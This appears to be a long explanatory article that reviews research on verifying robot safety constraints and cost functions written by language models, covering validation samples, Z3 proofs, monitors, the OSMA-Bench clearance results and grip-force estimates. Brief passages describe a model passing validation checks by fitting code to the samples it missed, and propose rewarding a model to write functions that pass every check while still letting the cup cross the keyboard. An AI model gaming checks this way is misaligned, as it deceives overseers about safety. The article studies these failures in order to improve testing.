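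Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing learning methods and tested them on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety problems. In 12 tasks, a simple wheeled or point-shaped robot moves among hazards, and in the other five, a running, hopping or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. None of the tasks involves a robot arm.

| Learning method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks counted as safe |
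|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |

A task counts as safe if its scaled cost is at most 1, so a "safe" policy may still break the rule occasionally. The gain in safety is large, but so is the loss of reward. With FISOR, the average reward fell by 72%. In one task, where a simulated car has to press buttons, the cost fell from 25.96 to 0.99, but the reward fell from 0.57 to 0.00, the level of the poorest recorded attempt, which leaves the safer policy of little use. Some loss was unavoidable because the original policies earned part of their reward by driving through hazards.

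The validation steps improved safety. When the team used the model's first function without testing it, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.45, and only eight tasks were safe by the same criterion, instead of 15. The reward hardly changed, rising from 0.14 to 0.15. One round of feedback lowered the cost to 1.35, and five rounds lowered it to 0.90. Leaving out the request for caution raised the cost to 1.51 but the reward only to 0.17, so the cost function's caution explains little of the lost reward.

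PROCO does not work with camera images, so a rule about a cup would need positions from perception software. The samples would then have to include that software's errors.

### What 100 samples can show

If a function misses a share *p* of unsafe situations, it passes *n* independent samples with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

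$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Samples without a miss | Miss rate could still be |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A check that scores perfectly on 100 samples could still have a miss rate of about 3%. If an arm would otherwise carry a cup over a laptop 20 times a day, a check with that miss rate would fail to stop it about four times a week.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and come from the situations the robot will meet. Recordings often break both assumptions. Moments from the same accident look alike, so 100 samples from ten accidents may provide little more information than ten independent ones, and the bound is then closer to 26%. Recordings may also leave out situations the robot will meet. The circular rule in the table would almost certainly fail a check using 100 points spread evenly over the laptop, but it would pass if the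 recorded arm always crossed the middle.

Regenerating the code against the same samples removes the guarantee, because the bound applies only to a function written without using those samples. Suppose each attempt independently misses 5% of unsafe situations. A single attempt has a 0.6% chance of passing all 100 samples, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 5.8%. Feedback can make the test even less reliable than repeated attempts do, because a model that saw the samples it had missed could add one line of code for each and pass without improving anywhere else. PROCO gives the model only a percentage, which makes this hard to do, but the 3% figure still no longer follows from the test.

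An exception is when revisions only ever move a single threshold, as in one of PROCO's own examples. A simulated walking robot had a speed limit. The first function flagged speeds above 95% of the limit and caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples. The second lowered the threshold to 90% and caught 99, and the third lowered it to 85%. (The first two missed cases despite their margins because the recordings give the speed at the end of each step, and the robot may have broken the limit mid-step.) The bound still holds here because, for a bad function to pass, all 100 samples would have to fall inside the widest danger zone that still misses more than 3% of cases, and the model's choices do not affect where that zone lies. This argument does not apply to revisions that change the logic.

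The remedy is to set some samples aside and use them only once, to test the final function. With 100 samples, a team could use 50 for revision and 50 for testing, and a perfect test score would put an upper bound of 5.8% on the miss rate. Testing Brunke and colleagues' prompt on held-out rules would likewise have given a fairer figure than its 99% recall.

### Passing a test suite in simulation

A simulation shows what the robot does with the code, which a list of labelled positions cannot. Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026), in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, built a development loop around such tests. Their robots were simulated and wheeled, and had no arms. One language model writes the controller, and a suite of automatic tests examines it at three levels:

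- Static tests look for required settings and forbidden libraries.
- Unit tests check single parts, for example that every point on a planned path lies in free space.
- End-to-end tests run the robot, which must reach its goal without a collision.

A second model reads the failures and edits the code. If the edited version also fails, this model adds rules to the prompt and the first model starts again. After one controller made too little progress, the new rules required it to turn away when an obstacle came close and to make an escape manoeuvre when it stopped getting closer to the goal.

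In five runs per model on a flat map, GPT-5.2's controllers passed on the first attempt twice and within five rounds every time. GPT-4o's controllers never passed on the first attempt and needed up to 15 rounds. The repair loop turns broken controllers into working ones. But the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to check the result, and every run in the 3D simulator used the same fixed world, so a pass there shows only that the controller works in that world. Tripathi and colleagues call the results ready to deploy, but that claim would need at least a test on a map that the repair loop had never used.

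*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary software usually comes with a test suite, but someone has to write the tests for robot programs, and those tests can be wrong. The paper cites an analysis of failed attempts by a system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of them, the success condition was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

Replacing the written condition with a vision-language model does not yet solve the problem. In a benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, the best of 13 such failure detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. If that detector recognised successes and failures equally well, it would pass 23 of every 100 failed attempts. A test suite, like a fitness score, can also leave out the hazard altogether.

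### Proofs for every input

Tests sample the possible inputs, while a solver can cover all of them. Z3, the solver in the systems below, takes a set of statements about numbers and searches for values that make all of them true. To prove that the original function forbids every position above the laptop, an engineer asks for a counterexample. With the cup at (*x*, *y*) and the laptop at (*x*<sub>L</sub>, *y*<sub>L</sub>), the request is

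$$|x-x_L|\le 0.17\ \text{ and }\ |y-y_L|\le 0.12\ \text{ and }\ \text{allowed}(x,y).$$

No such values exist, because the function returns `True` only when one of the two distances is larger. The property therefore holds for every position on the table. If the model had written 0.12 in both places, Z3 would have returned a counterexample, perhaps a cup 15 cm to the side of the centre. Testing a hundred positions sampled from the middle of the laptop would have missed that error.

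The proof covers only the written property, which does not include the cup's width. To protect the keyboard from a cup 8 cm wide, the engineer has to add 4 cm to both distances in the request. The original function will then fail the Z3 check.

SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), is designed to produce the properties systematically. Before planning starts, a language model checks the command for hazards. It examines the command itself, then the surroundings, then the person the robot serves, checking at each level for physical, psychological and operational hazards and for harmful consequences. Software links each hazard to a human-written template containing the conditions for preventing it.

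The gate then applies fixed rules to the command. It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. If critical information is missing, it stops and asks the user. It also stops if a hazard fits no template, and somebody has to write one. Otherwise it authorises the task and compiles a contract from the templates. For the cup, a contract could contain an invariant that the cup never enters the space above the laptop, a guard that the cup must be upright before the arm lifts it, and an abort condition that halts the arm if someone moves the laptop. Z3 checks the robot's plans against the contract.

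Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 commands, 30 simulated household scenarios and a real robot. They report that it significantly reduced the acceptance of defective commands but still accepted a high share of harmless ones.

The SafeGate paper criticises earlier solver-based methods for missing whatever the engineer did not think to check. SafeGate reduces that problem by stopping the task when a hazard has no template, but this works only if the model identifies the hazard. If the model's output omits spilled water, no template applies, the default rule authorises the task, and Z3 receives a contract that does not include the laptop. SafeGate's list of physical hazards also includes damage to objects, but its formal definition of a hazardous situation requires a person who is exposed to the hazard. A strict reading would exclude a soaked laptop in an empty room.

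In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) have the language model write both the specification and the code that Z3 checks against it. This saves human work, but a model that omits the laptop from one may also omit it from the other. On a real arm, their system reduced irreversible actions from 53 to 7 and raised the success rate from 10.6% to 57.5% compared with unchecked code.

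Z3 probably accounts for only a small part of the full system's improvement over unchecked code. The system also has the robot investigate before it acts, for example by checking whether a drawer is locked. In simulation, Ahn and colleagues also tested the baseline with solver-based checking but no investigation. Averaged over 16 test conditions, this version succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 36% for the unchecked code and 69% for the full system. The code's main weakness in these tests was missing information about the scene, which a logic check cannot supply.

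### A proved controller that stalls

The largest audit of generated control code comes from outside robotics. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) examined 174 controllers that language models had written for a simulated steel mill. For each pass of a hot slab through the rollers, a controller sets the thickness reduction, the waiting time and the rolling speed. The Z3 solver proved three safety properties for all 174: they never roll the slab thinner than its target, exceed the permitted reduction for one pass, or request a negative reduction. The complete audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller.

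The proofs relied on a list of permitted reductions that the simulator calculates and enforces at every pass. Z3 showed that every reduction on the list satisfies the three properties. This seems to be why both good and bad controllers passed, and it suggests that much of the safety came from the list rather than the generated code.

The controller with the best score still got stuck in five of 42 unfamiliar cases. In one of them, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the target was 2 mm and the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm. The slab was 15 nanometres too thick to finish in a single pass, so the code requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab didn't change and the controller repeated the request until time ran out. None of the 11 properties in the audit required progress, and Siboni and colleagues note that one more line would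 have caught the fault.

The same controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with four times for a simple hand-written one. The proofs still held, because they covered the commands and not the forces that the commands produce. Similarly, a proof that the arm never tilts the cup beyond 10 degrees does not rule out water sloshing out when the arm brakes.

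The audit tool had faults too. An early version kept a variable's old value whenever it could not translate a line, so it wrongly reported as proved, for 63 controllers, that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. One of these was the best controller, which requests a reduction of 2.0 mm for a 7.00 mm slab but 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab. Testing with 207 inputs did not reveal the error either. For another property, the tool compared a formula with itself and so reported a proof for all 174 controllers, while the corrected tool proves the property for 98. Siboni and colleagues found these errors because they audited a large population and looked into odd results. A team checking a single cup function would be less likely to notice them.

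### Monitors and human readers

A monitor checks the rule while the arm moves, using measured positions instead of assumed ones, so it can react when someone turns the laptop or pushes it across the table. Wan and colleagues describe rules that return a margin, which turns negative once the robot breaks the rule, like the value of a control barrier function. Some monitors predict the margin a little way ahead. Developers test the predictor on recordings with known outcomes, measure its errors, and allow for an error large enough to cover most of them.

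For the cup, suppose the predicted clearance is too large by at most 3 cm in 95% of recordings, and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop. At 0.2 m/s the cup travels 6 cm in that time, so the monitor has to start stopping the arm when the predicted clearance falls to 9 cm. A monitor that waits until `allowed` returns `False` would stop the cup above the keyboard.

In Code-as-Monitor, a model writes the monitoring code. Wan and colleagues group it with *Eureka* as a system in which the model supplies the rule used to judge the robot. A generated monitor needs as much checking as a generated constraint. If it calls the same function as the planner, it adds new measurements but repeats every mistake in that function, such as the assumption about which way the laptop faces. An independent rule would help more, such as stopping the arm whenever the depth camera detects any part of the laptop directly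 below the cup.

People can catch a different set of errors. A reader would probably notice the reversed comparison in the table, and might ask why the cup has no width. But readers can miss errors even in readable code. The steel controller's code has comments that name each step, yet the branch labeled "conservative" can never run, because an earlier line has already returned a result in every case it covers. The condition that causes the stall also looks harmless. Siboni and colleagues add that a single search produces dozens of candidates, too many to inspect by hand.

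Having a language model review the code takes less human effort, but results so far are mixed. Ahn and colleagues tested CodeSift, in which a model reviews the code without running it, on the real arm. Irreversible actions fell from 53 to 29, but the success rate stayed at 10.6% and compile errors were more frequent than without review. They attribute the poor results to reviews in which the model invented problems or facts. The code came from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, so current models may well review better.

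### What would settle the dispute

Supporters and critics can both accept these results but disagree about how often the written examples and properties omit a real hazard. None of the experiments measured this on a robot arm. PROCO's comparison with and without validation comes closest, but it used simulated robots without arms.

A suitable experiment would need two teams. The first would write the rules, the examples and the properties, have current models generate the functions, and apply all the checks. The second team, without seeing any of this material, would set up hazardous scenes on real tables, with wide cups, laptops at odd angles, and laptops that the arm hides from the camera. Each scene would have a harmless version. The final functions would be tested on these scenes once, with no regeneration afterwards. Showing at 95% confidence that a function misses fewer than 1% of hazards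 would take 299 independent hazardous scenes with no misses, or 473 with one.

Running unchecked functions on the same scenes would show how much the checks help. If functions that pass every check miss far fewer hazards than unchecked ones, the supporters are right about the value of code that people can test. Similar miss rates would mean the critics are right that the danger comes mostly from hazards nobody wrote down.

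The checks also need testing. Researchers could plant known faults, such as those in the table, and count how many each check catches and how many correct functions it rejects. Wan and colleagues also list a checker's behaviour under reward hacking as a way to validate it. Here, that would mean rewarding a strong model for writing functions that pass every check but still let the cup cross the keyboard.

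## From recognising a danger to choosing the right numbers

Tests and proofs can show that a program enforces a clearance of 30 cm, but not that 30 cm is the right clearance. That number often comes from the language model. Supporters of generated cost functions expect the model's general knowledge to shape the number, so that a robot gives a baby more room than a bin. Critics object that a model can write the same radius for both even when its general knowledge includes the fact that a baby needs more room.

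The most direct test of this point, from October 2026, uses simulated robots that drive around kitchens. The evidence on robot arms is mostly about grip force.

### The same route with a different obstacle

Bae, Han and colleagues built the test, OSMA-Bench, which they present in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*. It has 18 obstacles in three caution tiers:

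| Tier | Obstacles | Reason for the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Living | Human, boy, girl, baby, dog, cat | A collision can injure them, and they may move unpredictably |
| Fragile | Wine, water, hot chocolate, vase, floor pot, table lamp | A collision can cause breakage or spills |
| Robust | Trash bin, delivery box, cushion, cardboard box, wooden crate, bag | A collision usually does little harm |

Seven routes and five kitchens give 35 combinations, each with 18 scenes that differ only in the obstacle. Five of these scenes are excluded because the person in the way would also be the destination, leaving 625. The obstacles stay still. Software measures distance from surface to surface, so a large obstacle does not count as closer just because of its size.

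A robot that takes into account what an obstacle is should pass a baby at a greater distance, more slowly and more smoothly than it passes a bin. The Semantic Sensitivity Index (SSI) tests this with seven measures. One is the robot's smallest distance from the obstacle. The other six are the mean and maximum of its speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes), each divided by the distance to the obstacle, because a given speed is less cautious at 20 cm than at 1 m.

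For each measure, software averages the results within each tier and compares the three pairs of tiers. If there are no ties, the score is

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the expected order}-\text{pairs in the reverse order}}{3}.$$

The SSI is the average of τ over all seven measures and all combinations of kitchen and route. It runs from −1, where every pair is reversed, to 1, where every pair is in the expected order. A robot that ignores the type of obstacle should score about 0.

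Here is an invented case with one kitchen and one route:

| Measure | Robust | Fragile | Living | Pairs in order | τ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest distance (m) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Mean speed ÷ distance (per second) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Maximum speed ÷ distance (per second) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |

If acceleration and jerk follow the same pattern as speed, the seven scores are one 0.33, three 1s and three −0.33s, and the SSI is 0.33.

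The index measures only the order of the distances, so 30, 31 and 32 cm would score a perfect 1 even though the extra 2 cm would give a baby hardly any more protection. Bae and colleagues chose the expected order themselves, drawing on risk-assessment standards and research on robots around people, and they do not claim that it holds everywhere.

### Results for three kinds of system

The team tested four vision-language-action policies. They also built navigation versions of PIVOT and VoxPoser and ran each with eight vision-language models. With PIVOT, the model picks points for the robot to drive to and sets the speed in a separate answer. With VoxPoser, the model writes code that can give each obstacle a clearance and a speed. An A* search finds a path on a 2D floor map.

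| System | Reached the goal | Share of those without a collision | SSI, shared clean runs | SSI, all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vision-language-action policies | 28–69% | 41–58% | −0.60 to −0.26 | −0.05 to −0.02 |
| PIVOT | 48–96% | 78–90% | −0.14 to 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| VoxPoser | 53–100% | 95–99% | 0.17 to 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.63 |

Shared clean runs are runs in scenes that every model in the row completed without a collision. Using only these runs makes the models within a row comparable. Comparisons between rows are only suggestive, because each row covers different scenes and the systems also differ in camera views and controls.

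The strongly negative scores for the vision-language-action policies are based on only 6 of the 35 combinations. Over all runs, the scores are close to zero, so the policies probably ignore the type of obstacle. Their more basic problem is that they collided in about half of the runs in which they reached the goal.

In the shared clean runs, only VoxPoser scored above zero with every model. Bae and colleagues suspect this is because VoxPoser's code specifies clearances and speeds explicitly, while PIVOT leaves clearance implicit in the choice of points. Larger models were not consistently better. Moving from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised one model family's SSI from 0.17 to 0.38 with VoxPoser but lowered it from −0.06 to −0.14 with PIVOT.

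### Where the distinction weakens

To find out where the distinction gets lost, the team examined VoxPoser's code with one model, Qwen3.5-9B. They applied the index to the clearances and speeds that the model wrote, as well as to the robot's motion:

| How the model set the numbers | SSI of the numbers | SSI of the motion | Reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Numbers alone, no code | 0.98 | – | – |
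| Numbers and task code together | 0.45 | 0.38 | 98.6% |
| Together, with the fullest safety prompt | 0.57 | 0.51 | 98.2% |
| Two steps | 0.97 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Three steps | 0.93 | 0.58 | 95.7% |

The model put the tiers in almost perfect order when it had to give only a clearance and a speed for the obstacle, but its score fell by more than half when it set both quantities as part of the task code. The model therefore encoded the relevant knowledge but did not use much of it when writing the program.

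The average numbers suggest that omission explains part of the loss:

| | Living | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clearance written with the code | 47 cm | 12 cm | 34 cm |
| Clearance written in three steps | 51 cm | 36 cm | 29 cm |
| Speed written with the code | 49% | 99% | 91% |
| Speed written in three steps | 47% | 50% | 54% |

Speeds are percentages of the robot's normal speed. A vase needs at least as much room as a cardboard box, and the model's answers to separate questions did not contradict this. But the programs often set no clearance for fragile objects, and the analysis counts a missing clearance as 0 cm and a missing speed as 100%. The usual failure therefore differs slightly from the one critics describe, because the model often omits the radius instead of writing the same one for every object.

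In the two-step method, the model writes the task code without numbers and supplies the numbers in a separate answer. This restored nearly all of the lost order in the numbers, from 0.45 to 0.97, but the SSI of the motion rose only from 0.38 to 0.39.

### Numbers that have no effect

One program in the paper shows why better numbers did not improve the motion. In simplified form, it contains these two instructions:

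```
keep_clear("crawling baby", 50)                 # cm
slow_down("crawling baby", to=0.40, within=30)  # cm
```

The robot must stay 50 cm from the baby and slow to 40% of its normal speed within 30 cm. If it obeys the first instruction, it never gets close enough for the second to apply. The software also measures the slow zone to the centre of the robot's base, which on average passes another 36 cm outside the clearance boundary. The slow zone therefore has to satisfy

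$$\text{slow radius}\ \ge\ \text{clearance}+36\ \text{cm},$$

which is 86 cm in this example. The model had copied the 30 cm from an example in its prompt. With the ordinary code, the safety prompts and the two-step method, the robot did not enter its slow zone in any of the 625 scenes. A reviewer or an automatic test could catch this error by comparing the two radii.

The three-step method prevents this. The model chooses a clearance, then chooses a speed and a slow radius given that clearance, and then writes the task code. The model's slow radius was large enough in 59% of scenes. In the other 41%, software increased it to the minimum, so part of the improvement comes from a human-written rule.

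The SSI of the motion rose to 0.58, mainly because the robot now slowed down near living obstacles. Clearance did not improve. The model specified clearances in the right order in 34 of the 35 combinations, but the robot's actual distances followed that order in only one. On average, the robot passed 41 cm from living obstacles, 54 cm from fragile ones and 31 cm from robust ones.

Much of this reversal occurs because four of the six fragile obstacles stand on a table, which the robot has to avoid whatever clearance the model writes. Without those four, the distances were in the expected order in 62% of combinations. The planner also looks for the shortest path outside the forbidden area, and its objective doesn't reward extra room. A difference of more than 20 cm between requested clearances shrank to about 9 cm in the robot's motion.

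Slowing down also caused failures. All 22 runs that failed with the three-step method involved a living obstacle and a speed of 20% or less. In 17 of them the robot ran out of time, and in five it touched the obstacle while moving slowly past. Doubling the time allowed for each stretch of the path made only six of the failed runs succeed.

### What safety prompts change

The most detailed safety prompt instructed Qwen3.5-9B to set separate values for each object and to weigh both the likelihood and the consequences of a collision. This change in wording alone raised the motion's SSI from 0.38 to 0.51, which is more than half the increase that the three-step method achieved.

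With the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, a prompt telling the model to set values for each obstacle raised the SSI from 0.33 to 0.59, while the three-step method raised it to 0.44. But with that prompt, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.8% to 73.1%, compared with 89.4% for the three-step method. The SSI scores cover only the 217 scenes that all the compared methods completed cleanly. A separate step for the numbers is therefore not always the best way to improve the motion, although it helped both models put the numbers in order.

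The vision-language-action policies hardly responded to safety wording. The team tried five instructions on the most successful policy, a version of π<sub>0.5</sub>. The plainest named only the destination, and the most specific told the robot to slow to half speed near the named obstacle and keep a wider distance. The policy reached the goal without a collision in 38.7% of runs with the plainest instruction and 34.7% with the most specific. The SSI stayed between −0.05 and 0.03 throughout. Another version of π<sub>0.5</sub> reached the goal in 47.7% of runs with the plain instruction but only 14.2% with the specific one.

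The team also had a VLM choose among four simulated continuations of each movement. Clean successes rose from 37.9% to 44.6%, but the SSI fell from −0.06 to −0.20. The continuations typically differed by only about 10 cm, so the VLM had little to choose between.

In at least one of these policies, GR00T N1.5, the part that generates movement receives information about the type of obstacle. A simple classifier given the data that reaches this part identified which of the 18 obstacles was present 61.7% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The classifier may have used other clues in the scene, and the result does not show that the policy uses the information.

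### How far these results reach

OSMA-Bench supports the critics on the narrow point that some current systems show safety knowledge in their answers but don't apply it to the robot's motion. It tested compact models with public weights, the largest with 35 billion parameters, because Bae and colleagues wanted models that could run on a robot. It did not test the leading models of late 2026, which may write more complete programs.

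The detailed analysis also used a single run of each scene. When the team changed only the colours and materials of the kitchen, clean successes with the fullest safety prompt rose from 88.6% to 98.2%. The three-step method had the highest SSI in both versions, at 0.63 and 0.58.

The tests also covered only driving, not dangers that depend on what an arm is holding.

### Grip forces on real arms

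Researchers can measure how much grip force an object needs, so they can test whether a model's estimates are the right size as well as in the right order. *Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 129 household objects. A real arm gripped each object lightly, began to lift it, and tightened its grip whenever the object slipped. The final force was the minimum that the object needed. Three VLMs then estimated that force from a photograph.

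| Model | Average error, photograph only | Average error, with measured examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.86 N | 0.56 N |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.14 N | 0.46 N |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.52 N | 0.43 N |

The examples were six or seven similar objects with their measured forces. In a further test on the arm, with 30 objects and five grasps each, Gemini 3 Flash chose a suitable force 63% of the time without examples and 87% with them. The examples cut the share of forces that were far too high (more than three times the minimum or at least 4 N above it) from 34% to 1.3%, but raised the share that were too weak from 3% to 11.3%. The arm's slip correction fixed all of those weak grasps.

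The models usually recognised the object, so most of the error came from the physics. For an open cracker box weighing 236 g, the model estimated a friction coefficient of about 0.6. Dividing the box's weight by this coefficient gives a minimum grip force of 3.9 N, and the model output 5.5 N, which crushed the box. About 2 N would have been enough, because the gripper's soft fingers hold objects better than this formula predicts. For a champagne glass that needed 1 N, the estimates ranged from 3.6 to 7 N.

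These models did not have to write task code, so separating the numbers from the code cannot fully solve the problem. A model can rank a baby above a bin but may still get the size of each number wrong. Measured examples corrected much of that error, and similar examples helped more than randomly chosen ones.

An older system provides a closer parallel to the separate steps in OSMA-Bench. Xie, Valentini and colleagues (2024), in *DeliGrasp*, had GPT-4 estimate an object's mass *m* and friction coefficient μ, and calculated the grip force as

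$$F=\frac{mg}{\mu},$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A real arm gripped 12 delicate objects, ten times each, and succeeded 80% of the time. When GPT-4 chose the force directly, the arm succeeded 70% of the time. With 120 grasps per method, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

The intermediate numbers were also inaccurate. GPT-4 overestimated mass by a factor of 2.5 on average, but its errors sometimes offset each other. For a paper cup of water, it guessed a mass of 250 g instead of 106 g and a friction coefficient of 0.6, where the researchers assumed 0.33. The resulting force was 4.1 N, compared with their reference of 3.1 N. That reference depends on an assumed friction coefficient, so it is less reliable than the measured forces in *Exp-Force*.

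In the same study, GPT-4 recognised that an avocado was larger than usual but did not raise its weight estimate. It estimated 200 g for both an ordinary avocado and a "larger avocado" that weighed about 306 g, and the arm lifted the larger one in only 20% of attempts. When the prompt made the model compare the object with lighter, heavier and typical ones, the estimate rose to 250 g and the success rate to 80%.

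The accuracy required of a gripping force depends on the object. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026) gives the force needed to lift a simulated object and the force that damages it. Each side of the gripper has to press an egg with about 0.4 N to lift it, and damages it at about 5 N. For a walnut, the figures are 0.1 N and 64 N. An error of 10 N could therefore damage the egg but would not matter for the walnut. Checking whether a generated number falls within the object's safe range is a better test than measuring its distance from a single ideal value.

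### Distances and speeds in safety standards

For robots near people, industrial standards offer a way to calculate distances. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes formulas for the protective separation distance, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, the robot must be able to stop before a possible impact. If the robot approaches at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a* after a reaction time *T*, and the person approaches at speed *v*<sub>h</sub>, the distance needed is

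$$S=v_h\Bigl(T+\frac{v}{a}\Bigr)+vT+\frac{v^2}{2a}+C,$$

where *C* allows for sensor error. Suppose *T* is 0.1 s, *a* is 2 m/s² and *C* is 0.1 m:

| Robot's speed | Person standing still | Person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 m/s | 14 cm | 50 cm |
| 0.50 m/s | 21 cm | 77 cm |

The average clearance of 51 cm that Qwen3.5-9B wrote for living obstacles would be ample for a person standing still. If the person were walking towards the robot, it would be just enough at the lower speed and too little at the higher one. A model that knows people are vulnerable still needs the robot's reaction time and braking rate to choose the right clearance, or a program that uses them to calculate it. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the standard covers industrial robots and the formula doesn't apply to a cup and a laptop.

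An engineer can also put the required numbers in the prompt, but some models do not follow them reliably. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave language models five rules for a humanoid robot, including a limit of 30% speed within 1 m of a person and a full stop within 0.5 m. The main tests used text commands and invented sensor readings, with no moving robot. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had few or no violations, while GPT-4o-mini had up to 13 in a session of 100 commands. Only Gemini consistently reduced the speed to the limit instead of refusing to move, which would be a false rejection. All of these are small or older models. The paper recommends enforcing fixed limits with ordinary software instead of a language model.

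### Weights and fixed settings

Weights are harder to calibrate than distances or forces because they have no meaning outside their cost function. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues considered it unreliable to have a language model choose weights directly for their wheeled robot. Instead, the model rates the importance of each cost term from 0 to 10, and their system divides each rating by the average. Ratings of 5, 2 and 2 become weights of 1.67, 0.67 and 0.67. The model sets physical quantities such as speed directly because, in their experience, it gives reasonable values for them, but they don't report this as a measured result.

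This conversion keeps the weights within a sensible range, but it limits which weights the model can set. Ratings of 10, 4 and 4 produce the same weights as 5, 2 and 2. No term can count more than ten times as much as another unless the model rates the other at zero. That may be too little for a safety rule that should hold even when following it requires a long detour.

People can also fix the numbers in advance, as Sosa Guzmán and colleagues do for the height of the forbidden pillar and Brunke and colleagues do for cautious movement. The model then cannot write a bad number, but it can make fewer distinctions. A robot that has only normal and cautious movement can treat a baby differently from a bin, but it must treat a baby and a vase the same way if both call for caution.

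### A test with measured limits

Settling the point for robot arms would take matched scenes like those in OSMA-Bench and measured limits like those in *Exp-Force*. Researchers could put a laptop, a stack of paper and a plastic tray in the same place in turn, and have the arm carry an open cup of water past each one. Before the test, they would jolt the cup at several speeds and record how far the water lands, to find a safe clearance for each speed. Ranking the objects by how badly water damages them would give the expected order.

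Leading models would then supply the numbers under three conditions: without task code, within task code, and within task code that cannot run unless every nearby object has a clearance and a speed. The third condition would show whether the models leave numbers out or choose them badly. If it removed most of the gap between the first two conditions, requiring the numbers would be enough to fix the problem. If the gap remained, the task code itself would be making the models' numbers worse.

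The researchers would have to score the size of each number as well as the order, and check that the arm's motion matches the motion specified in the program. They should also repeat the test with measurements from a few spills included in the prompt. If the model then chose safe clearances for new cups and objects, its main weakness would be missing measurements, which a robot's owner could supply.

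## Failures in unusual scenes

A well-chosen clearance around a laptop protects it only if the robot's software detects the laptop and the rule suits the scene. Supporters of generated constraints expect a language model to handle rare scenes better than an engineer's fixed rules, because its general knowledge covers raccoons, candles and loose lids. Critics reply that the model's code reduces this knowledge to a few lines about named objects, which can be wrong in scenes unlike those the code was written for.

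The two sides often have different failures in mind. At least six kinds have different causes:

| Cause | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is not a visible object | The arm carries a plastic bag past a hot stove | The map marks the stove but not the hot air around it |
| The detector misses or mislabels an object | A closed black laptop looks like a tray | The laptop gets no protection |
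| The object is right but its state is wrong | The cup is empty | The arm takes a needless detour |
| The surroundings change the risk | A shelf covers the laptop | The rule blocks a safe path |
| The rule is conditional | The arm must avoid the stove only when it is on | The code treats the stove as always on or always off |
| The scene changes but the stored code does not | Someone puts a phone next to the laptop | The phone gets no protection |

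### Hazards that are not objects

Seffo and colleagues rebuilt VoxPoser for the simulated wheeled robot and four scenarios they had used to test STPR. In their version, a language model only picks out the names of relevant objects. The usual perception software locates them, and their 3D points become obstacles for the same search algorithms.

| Scenario | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security camera | The method could not express the rule | A field of view is not an object in the image |
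| Hole in the floor | The robot went round the hole | The segmentation program could outline the hole |
| Raccoon in the kitchen | The robot's path still went through the kitchen | The obstacle points covered the raccoon but not the room |
| Fireplace | The robot passed too close | The obstacle points covered the fireplace but not its heat |

Seffo and colleagues conclude that a method based on visible objects cannot handle such rules. Their test supports a narrower claim, because they removed the programs that the language model writes to build maps in the original VoxPoser. With those programs, a model that knew the fireplace's position and heat output could have marked a ball of the right radius around it, and it could have filled in the kitchen or the camera's cone of view in a similar way. The replication therefore tests what happens when a robot treats an object's outline as the whole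 hazard, and it provides little evidence about how well a model writes map code.

STPR did not have to discover the invisible hazards, because its prompt described them.

Objects such as cones sometimes mark an invisible boundary. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system for mobile robots without arms. While the robot drives, a VLM looks at camera images and writes rules such as "around the wet-floor sign" or "between the cones". For "between", software marks the whole area the cones enclose, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out, even though it could fit through the gaps. This works when something in view reveals the danger and one of CORE's four spatial relations describes it.

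### Objects that perception misses

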